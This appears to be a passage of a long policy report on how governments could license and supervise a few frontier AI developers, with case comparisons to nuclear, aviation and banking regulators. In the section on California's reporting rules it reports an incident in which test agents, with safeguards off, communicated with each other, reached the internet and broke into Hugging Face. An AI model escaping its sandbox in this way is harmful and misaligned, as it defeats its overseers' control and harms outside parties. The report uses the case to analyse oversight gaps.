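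David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would control the regulation for their own benefit. The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators would cost a newcomer proportionally more than Anthropic, and Amodei also wants to crack down on distillation, one of the cheapest ways for a follower to catch up. But the speed limit would hold back whichever firm has the most capable model and give its rivals time to close the gap. A leading company would have little reason to request that if it only wanted to protect its position.

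### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This approval would be a licence to release, and the pause amounts to refusing every licence to train until the rules are written.

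*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, applies the prohibition to any "person or entity", whatever their size or revenue. People who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The barrier-to-entry argument has little force against a prohibition because it does not require a list of permitted firms. However, the approval stage for other advanced systems would raise the same problem as any licence.

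The bill's practical reach depends on its definitions. A system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. On a broad reading, the best models of late 2026 already qualify. The bill would then force the five leading developers to withdraw their main products, and could make it a crime to modify a strong open-weight model, which thousands of people can do.

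The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress in which it was introduced. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

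## Monitoring whether developers comply

A registration or licence records what a developer promised on one date, and someone then has to check whether the developer keeps that promise. The fourth premise, that close supervision of a few firms costs less and works better than light supervision of many, matters most at this stage.

### Ten firms or ten thousand

Suppose a regulator has 40 inspectors, each of whom can do five thorough inspections a year. With 10,000 firms to oversee, it could inspect only 2% of them each year and would have to hope that the threat of penalties deterred the rest from breaking the rules. With ten firms, it could assign four inspectors to each one all year, long enough to learn which safety tests the firm runs and who can overrule the results.

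But a short list also takes away some of a supervisor's usual tools, including comparison between firms. Suppose each of eight developers averages one reportable safety incident a year. The probability that a developer has none in a given year is e^−1, or 37%, so about three of the eight would have none by chance alone. A developer that reports nothing may be careful, lucky or hiding something, and the count doesn't show which. Among 10,000 such firms, about 3,700 should report nothing, so if 6,000 did, officials would know that many were under-reporting.

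Having so few developers also makes it hard to keep published statistics anonymous. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incident reports each year, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If only two developers filed reports, each could subtract its own from the total and learn the other's. Outsiders could often guess too, because serious incidents tend to reach the news. Statistical agencies commonly withhold any figure that comes from fewer than three firms, but that rule would remove much of California's summary. A law written for eight companies might work better if it named them and kept only the sensitive details confidential.

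The supervisor also depends on the firms for expertise, because few people other than the firms' staff and the testers they let in have examined a frontier model before its release.

### The EU's first requests

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its AI Office now has three powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as an escalating sequence:

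1. It can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code.
3. It can order the provider to fix a problem and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

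A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can negotiate with the provider first and make its promises legally binding. A separate regulation on how evaluations and fines work took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would let the Commission demand a model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it.

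The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named them. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

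Thirty is more than twice the number of companies on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of developers above 10^25 FLOP, but most of the requests were probably not about frontier risks. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

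Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them. One advantage of a short list of firms is that officials can call the people they need. But relying on these contacts means that the firms officials know best may face the fewest formal questions, and the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a formal request but not for giving a vague answer in a meeting.

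### How many people the AI Office has

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

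If all 38 newcomers joined the AI Office's safety unit of 40, it would have almost 80 people. That is six or seven officials for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, compared with one official for every 128 firms on a register of 10,000. It is also about the number needed to give 32 releases a year a 90-day review, though the AI Office does not have to approve releases. The newcomers may also have to deal with deepfakes and watermarks, so the number of staff supervising frontier developers would probably be lower.

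Others think the office needs many more staff. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. Money is part of the staffing problem. The office started with €46.5 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million. At least two of the office's staff left for the institute in 2025.

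The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises it on testing models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The practice of stationing evaluators inside developers is at an earlier stage. The European AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought people to advise, at another workshop planned for July, on how independent and well qualified external evaluators should be. Officials would probably have to settle that before placing evaluators inside a company.

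### What California collects

California's SB 53 has produced documents since January 2026, but the state has less power to check them. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists its required contents, which include:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
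- how it uses third parties to assess risks
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it identifies and responds to serious safety incidents
- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a report on a new model before deploying it. The developer must tell Cal OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

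Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. An incident in July 2026 shows why internal use matters. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. The agents found a way to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). A law that applied only to released models would not have covered most of what led up to this. But the developers write the summaries themselves, and quarterly reporting is slow when a developer can train a large model in days.

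Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, so precise promises expose it to much more risk of penalties than vague ones. With only about five frameworks to read, officials can compare them and ask why one company commits to a test that another leaves out, but they can do little about the answer. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that SB 53 omits the annual third-party audits that SB 1047 would have required.

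On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, to fill this gap. It would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the bill to pass in similar form once legislators fix some technical problems, and notes that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author.

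### Carnegie's review of the California law

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues of how to implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* explains the law as a response to a dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, but serious harm may occur while they wait for evidence. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and leaves public bodies to verify it. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

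Singer and colleagues count the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape the system for years, along with how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. An earlier Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary shows why the choice of companies matters. DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

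The right number of firms depends on what the reports are for. A wider list is better for learning about AI risks, because officials may learn something from a smaller laboratory's incidents that they would not learn from the leaders'. But each added firm leaves fewer inspectors to catch violations at the others. California can partly avoid this conflict by asking for incident reports from many developers and inspecting only the largest. SB 53 already divides its reporting duties roughly this way.

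Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical but insufficient first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Evaluation capacity is the most urgent for compliance, because the state currently must take much of what developers say on trust, with little ability to verify it.

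### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Close supervision raises the first term. The small number of firms does nothing for the second, which legislators set.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation in California and $1 million for the first violation in New York. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, about OpenAI's annualised rate in late 2026, $1 million is 0.002% of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion.

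Suppose the company could release a model a few days earlier by skipping a safety test it had promised to run. If the head start were worth 2% of one week's revenue, the gain would be about $20 million. The table shows the probability of detection needed to deter the company for this gain and two others.

| Gain from breaking the rule | Needed with a $1 million penalty | Needed with a $1.5 billion penalty |
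|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 0.03% |
| $20 million | Impossible | 1.3% |
| $200 million | Impossible | 13% |

A $1 million penalty would not deter a company that stood to gain $20 million by breaking the rule, even if detection were certain. This seriously qualifies the fourth premise, because a supervisor could catch every violation and still change nothing if breaking the rule were more profitable than obeying it.

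The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two systems. One episode can involve several violations, and a public finding that a company lied about safety could drive away customers and staff. But California's attorney general has to win a civil case to collect a penalty, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes, so the office that receives the incident reports cannot fine anyone.

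The EU's 3% is also a maximum. If the Commission typically fined a tenth of it, the chance of detection needed to deter a developer who would gain $20 million by breaking the rules would rise from 1.3% to 13%. Christoph points out that the Commission opened several early cases against large online platforms under the Digital Services Act but imposed no fines in the first year. McNeil adds that recent EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, which may make the Commission more cautious. Developers probably worry more about the Commission's power to order a model off the market than about a fine.

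Fines based on a percentage of revenue also fail when a laboratory has no revenue. The EU addresses this by setting the maximum fine at no less than €15 million. SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $14 million for a training run costing $140 million. Such a penalty grows with the size of the model, whether or not the company sells it.

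### Logging every chip-hour

Penalties also require evidence, and outside observation can't show what a developer's chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the most detailed way to find out. Their aim is to slow the development of more capable AI, but the monitoring system could support many other rules. It has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and who started it. Depending on the job, the log also identifies the model and the data.
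2. **Sorting.** The company converts all chip types into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and separates work that makes AI more capable from everything else. AI systems do part of the sorting and people do the rest. The company also estimates how much computing power sat idle.
3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the totals, its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
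4. **Verification.** A third-party auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on filters that catch misuse and 4% on other research, and leaves 7% idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but the company later trains on the results, so it counts towards capability research and brings that share to 66%.

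Even with a short list of firms, a supervisor still needs some sampling, such as the random choice of 30 projects. The supervisor can examine all five leading developers, but each runs far more jobs than anyone could read about. If 10% of the compute in the "other" category were really capability research, a random draw of 30 projects would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2% were, it would do so 45% of the time. Whoever read the project descriptions would still have to recognise the research from them.

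### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic system is reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company were under strong pressure to cheat. The estimate comes from an analysis, not a trial at a working company. In a blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they published quickly and were not very confident in any given detail.

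The estimate assumes that the auditor knows about all the compute the company uses, including what it rents, and can compare the log with what the chips did. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, separates checking that the visible compute matches the company's account from checking that the company isn't hiding any other compute. Outside estimates of data-centre capacity could help with the second task. The estimate also assumes that the line between capability research and other work is clear enough for two honest people to sort most jobs the same way, though Dean and Larsen admit that it has many edge cases.

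Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on the rule. Suppose the error is six percentage points of a company's total compute. If a law capped capability research at 20%, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%. That is far below the 66% in the example, so officials could still tell that the company had slowed down. But OpenAI was using roughly 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6% of that is about 105,000. At 40% of their peak speed, those could perform 10^26 operations in four weeks, so the same audit couldn't rule out a single training run above California's threshold.

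Such limits may soon become law. California's SB 27 would impose its cap on research compute from April 2027. Lifland and colleagues explain that it would also bar the biggest developers, for a set period, from using a new model to automate that research. Lifland argues that officials would need compute logs to enforce a waiting period as well, because they would have to know that no chips inside the company were running the restricted model. The same applies to the 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's plan.

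The small number of firms makes this kind of monitoring easier. Five developers reporting every two weeks would produce 130 disclosures a year, and 40 would produce 1,040. Each audit would also require people who understand that company's software, and there are not enough of them for 40 companies. But the monitoring would greatly reduce confidentiality, because an auditor could see from the log what each of five fierce competitors is working on.

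Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks. A false disclosure would then risk a $1 million penalty, which is too little to deter these companies. Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports.

### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

A compute log shows how a company uses its chips but not whether the resulting model is safe. To judge safety, a supervisor needs people who can test the model. In an ordinary black-box test, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators also need to examine a model's internals to find risks that its answers don't reveal. Developers reasonably worry that such access could expose their models to theft, and the paper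 discusses technical safeguards that would let evaluators work remotely while protecting the company's data.

Evaluators see only what they ask to see, so they can miss problems that employees could report. The Commission opened a reporting channel for employees in November 2025, well before it could fine anyone. Contractors, shareholders and managers can also use it, and all reports can be anonymous (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

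SB 53's specific protections cover a narrower group: employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments limited who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who runs the computing cluster and knows exactly how large a training run was may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Broader protection would cost the state little and would be particularly useful with few firms, where one informed employee can reveal much of what the industry is doing. But anonymity is fragile here too. If only ten people knew about a cancelled safety test, their employer could probably work out who reported it.

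Supervisors can also learn of incidents too late from the companies themselves. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained after the Hugging Face incident that the EU had found out about it from a company blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### When supervisors come to share the firms' view

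An inspector who spends years with one developer may start to see its problems as the developer does, even if nobody offers a bribe. The inspector relies on the company's engineers for explanations, likes some of them and may hope to join them. Critics blame this kind of closeness for American aviation regulators' failures in overseeing Boeing. The danger is greater with ten firms than with ten thousand because the same few people meet repeatedly.

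The notes on authors in *Trust but Verify* show how small this field is. Since working on the study, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen has joined Cal OES, which receives California's incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised on the study and co-wrote the proposal to regulate firms instead of models, has moved to OpenAI. These moves show why strict rules about ties to the industry are hard to impose, though nothing here suggests that their work was biased.

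One remedy is to rotate inspectors between companies, in line with Anderljung and colleagues' suggestion of moving officials between roles. Rotation also helps when there are few firms, because someone who has inspected three developers can compare them in ways that statistical analysis doesn't allow. But with each move, the regulator loses months of learning about one company's systems, and the inspector takes that company's secrets to a competitor.

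Another way to catch problems is to have several supervisors. If three agencies each had a 50% chance of noticing a problem, and their judgements were independent, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. American states fall well short of that independence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how the laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so officials in all three will read much the same documents from the same companies. Narayan suggests that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would expose a company that told two states different things, but it would not add new observations. The EU is a better second supervisor because it can examine the models itself.

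Independent funding is the third remedy. New York's office gets its money from the companies it oversees, while the EU's AI Office has a public budget. A levy need not compromise a supervisor if the law fixes the amount and the companies can't withhold it. A developer should not choose and pay its own auditor, because a strict auditor would risk losing one of only five or ten possible clients. The supervisor could instead collect the fee and assign the auditor. The EU's draft rules on model evaluations moved towards this by setting independence criteria for outside experts and requiring open selection, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. But if the criteria excluded everyone a leading developer had recently paid, the Commission might struggle to find enough qualified experts.

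## Reactors, airliners, banks and refrigerants compared

Governments have long supervised industries with few large producers. American nuclear power comes from 55 plants, and two companies build most of the world's large airliners. Regulators name 29 banks as important to the whole financial system. In the 1980s a small group of chemical companies made nearly all the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In each case officials had to find the firms, learn what they were doing and hire enough people to act on what they learned. They would have to do the same with AI developers.

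### Nuclear reactors

The 55 American plants held 94 reactors in January 2026, according to the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC OIG, 2026). Some official documents give 95 because they include Palisades in Michigan, which had returned to operational status in 2025 but had not yet restarted, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Reactors are easy to find because a company needs an NRC licence to build and run one, and the plant stays in the same place for decades. The fuel is also measurable. It comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count, and companies report their nuclear material to a national database.

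The NRC also monitors each plant from the inside through at least two resident inspectors, a rule that the NRC (2026) kept when it revised its inspections in March. They work at the plant full time and can go anywhere in it without warning. Specialists from regional offices also visit. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) gives a total of 5,081 staff hours per site in 2025, even though a government shutdown cut some inspections. At 1,760 working hours per person a year, that is about three full-time people for each plant.

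Besides three people per plant, the NRC has to pay for researchers, lawyers and managers. It budgeted $682 million for operating reactors in the 2026 fiscal year, or about $12 million per plant. At that rate, an agency overseeing eight AI developers would spend about $99 million a year, ten times the $10 million used earlier to illustrate New York's levy.

The companies pay nearly all of this. The NRC first subtracts what it expects to earn by billing for particular services, then divides most of the rest equally among the reactors (Federal Register, 2026). Each reactor owes $5.554 million, plus $325,000 towards the oversight of spent fuel and closed plants. If one of the 95 reactors closed, the others would each pay about 1% more, whereas the loss of one of eight AI developers would raise the others' shares by 14%. Congress has also capped the fee at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation,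 so it can't rise without limit as other reactors close.

The NRC sets fees for fuel factories according to how much regulatory work each type creates. The two that handle highly enriched uranium pay $5.8 million each, while the three that make low-enriched fuel pay $2 million each. New York could use a similar method to decide the basis for its AI developers' "pro rata shares."

Inspectors on site don't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors throughout. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for checks by the end of 2001 but let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's finances had influenced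 the decision.

Regulators can also lose staff and inspection time during a long run without accidents. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, together with other recent and proposed savings, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%. NRC staff called this the most substantial change to the inspection process since it began in 2000. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) gives the reasons: plants have performed better over 25 years, some inspections found very little, and a presidential order and an act of Congress both called for reform. Inspectors will do some work remotely when documents and interviews are enough. The agency also hired only 72 people in the first nine months of the fiscal year, while losing 357.

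The cut may be justified, since 90 of the 95 reactors were in the best performance category for 2025. But with so few reactors, it could take decades to tell from the accident record. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and weaker inspection doubles that chance. The average wait for an accident somewhere in the country would fall from 105 years to 53. An AI regulator overseeing eight firms would have the same difficulty showing that its inspections were worth the money.

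Reactors differ from AI models most in how slowly they change. Plant owners need the NRC's approval for many changes, and they submitted 113 requests to amend their licences between April and June 2026. The NRC aims to decide each request within 12 months and had 310 open at the end of June. A leading AI developer can release several new models within a year. An inspector could count a data centre's chips as easily as a reactor's fuel assemblies, but couldn't tell from the count what a model trained on those chips can do.

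### Large airliners

Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft by type, approving a design once and then checking that the factory builds each aircraft to it. Every aircraft has a serial number and a registration, so a regulator can identify almost any of them.

Observability is much harder, because the FAA has too few specialists to check all the parts and software in a modern airliner. The agency therefore lets some of the manufacturer's employees carry out checks on its behalf, under what is called Organization Designation Authorization. About 1,000 people at Boeing hold this authority, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. World of Aviation reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees when the Transportation Department's inspector general examined it in 2021.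 The figures come from different years, but they imply roughly 21 delegated Boeing employees for each employee in the FAA office.

The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, shows what can happen under this arrangement. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. The software relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep control, and the aircraft crashed. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit of the same aircraft the day before had recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use.

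On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered the software on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA then invited NASA and aviation authorities from nine other jurisdictions to join it in reviewing how it had approved the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019) reported that October. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to properly assess how Boeing proposed to certify it, according to AIN (2019). It also found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the aircraft's new design, Insurance Journal (2019) reports. Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the software, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

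In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) reported that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Some of the FAA engineers responsible for the approval did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. A regulator that learns about a product mainly from the company can complete every required step and still miss a fatal flaw.

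The House committee's report is the most critical of the three, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote it, so its wording may be partly political. But the committee had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and the other two inquiries also found that the FAA understood too little about MCAS.

Delegated employees work for both the company and the public. The international reviewers found signs of "undue pressures" on those at Boeing. A worker at the engine maker GE told the Senate Commerce Committee that they had to prepare engines to pass tests and run those same tests for the FAA. In 2024 an expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA conducted more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations. Some delegated employees doubted that Boeing's system for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation.

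The FAA had not fixed its side of the problem either. More than five years after the second crash, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that these processes were not effective. Gilbert (2024), in *DOT IG*, reports that FAA managers had started a request to give Boeing's delegated staff more functions without knowing about open investigations into undue pressure on those staff.

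AI oversight already relies on developers' own tests, and in one respect it is weaker than the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Boeing employees with delegated authority act on the FAA's behalf and under its rules, whereas the people who write California's quarterly risk summaries answer only to their employer. The auditors that California's AB 1 would place inside AI companies would be closer to the NRC's resident inspectors, provided the state chose and paid them.

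Aviation regulators had one power that an AI regulator may lack. After the second crash, they grounded every 737 MAX in the world, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. They could do this because airlines can't hide or copy an airliner. But there are only two large manufacturers, so regulators can't keep one out of the market indefinitely without leaving airlines short of aircraft. An AI regulator with five leading developers might face similar pressure if hospitals and banks came to depend on one of them.

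### Global banks

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from large economies, publishes a list each November of banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The latest edition came out on 25 November 2026. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) lists 29 banks, the same number as in 2025, divided into five groups called buckets. Banks in a higher bucket must hold more capital, which is money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses. The extra capital is set as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

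| Bucket | Capital surcharge | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1: JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2.0% | 5: Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

The top surcharge bucket is deliberately left empty to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. Only two banks changed buckets in 2026. BNP Paribas's surcharge rose to 2%, and the Japanese bank MUFG's fell to 1% (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*).

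The buckets come from a score that the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, designed. It uses 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, and complexity. For each indicator, the calculation is:

score = (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

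A bank's score is the average of its five category scores, each of which is the average of the indicators in that category. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* describes the full method. Under the American version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank that scores 130 or more counts as systemically important.

Suppose a bank has 3% of the sample's total size, 2% of its cross-border activity, 2% of its links, 1% on the replacement measures and 4% of its complexity. Its category scores are 300, 200, 200, 100 and 400, which average 240. That puts it in bucket 2, which starts at 230. If it simplified its business until its share of complexity fell to 3%, its score would drop to 220, moving it to bucket 1. With $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need $2.5 billion less capital. The scoring system therefore gives the bank a reason to become less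 dangerous, while a single training-compute threshold doesn't give one to an AI developer far above it.

Scores are relative, so a correction to one bank's figures changes every bank's score, as the Basel Committee points out. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change. The sample's scores can add up to no more than 10,000, so the formula alone could list at most 76 banks (10,000 ÷ 130), though supervisors can still add a bank by judgement. A compute threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep a regulator's list short in the same way.

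As a rough comparison, the same formula applied only to AI chips would give OpenAI about 1,100 points at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI about 400. JPMorgan's bucket runs from 430 to 529, so by this measure the leading AI developers are about as dominant as the largest banks, or more so. The cutoff of 130 would correspond to 208,000 H100-equivalents, but a developer could train a 10^26 FLOP model in 90 days with 32,000 chips, which would score 20. A regulator that relied on market share would therefore identify the largest firms but could miss a smaller one with a dangerous model.

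A broader AI score could add users, revenue and the number of businesses that depend on each developer. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) reports that size has become a weaker driver of banks' recent scores, and the FSB found that complexity affected the latest score changes more than any other category.

FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) requires the banks on it to meet a capital surcharge, hold extra debt that can absorb losses in a failure, plan how authorities could wind them up, and meet higher standards for risk management. The process is slow. The 2025 list used data from the end of 2024 for most banks, and any higher surcharge takes effect in January 2027. In those two years, frontier training compute would grow about 25-fold at Epoch AI's estimated rate.

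Supervisors work inside the biggest banks. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American regulator, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan. That year the bank's London trading unit lost more than $6 billion after the bank understated the risks of its positions. The examiners could ask for almost anything, but a bank of that size produces more information than 65 people can read, so they had to know which trades to ask about.

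The worst American failures of 2023 were of banks below the top tier. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets and was not on the FSB's list. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic on 1 May. To stop the panic, the government protected all deposits at the first two, including those above the normal insurance limit. It used an exception that Congress had reserved for threats to the whole financial system, even though the rules had not treated either bank as systemically important.

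Supervisors had known Silicon Valley Bank was in trouble. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, and concluded that officials had been too slow to force changes. It also blamed weaker rules. In 2018 Congress had raised the asset threshold at which the strictest standards automatically applied from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the Fed had then relaxed its requirements for banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank.

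Being on the list didn't guarantee a bank's safety either. Credit Suisse was on it in March 2023, when the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over. Credit Suisse's plans for its own failure were available, but the authorities chose a merger because they feared that using the plans would spread the panic.

The EU uses a simpler threshold for online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission designates any platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies must publish their user numbers every six months, which gives the Commission a public figure to start from. It designated the first 19 services in April 2023. Companies have still disputed which users count. The fashion retailer Zalando objected that many of its visitors never saw products from outside sellers, the part of its business that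 the Act covers, but an EU court ruled against it in 2025 because Zalando couldn't separate those visitors from the rest. A user threshold makes sense for platforms because the harm from a post grows with its audience, but it would not cover an AI model that a company uses only internally.

AI developers resemble banks in that they are large, complicated and closely connected, and a failure at one could hurt people who never dealt with it. But bank supervisors have an agreed measure of safety. They can calculate how large a loss a bank's capital would absorb, and require more capital from a more dangerous bank. Nobody can yet calculate how much more safety testing would offset a given increase in a model's abilities.

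### Ozone-depleting refrigerants

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays and filled insulating foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Millions of people and businesses used CFCs in the 1980s, but few companies made them, with only five in the United States.

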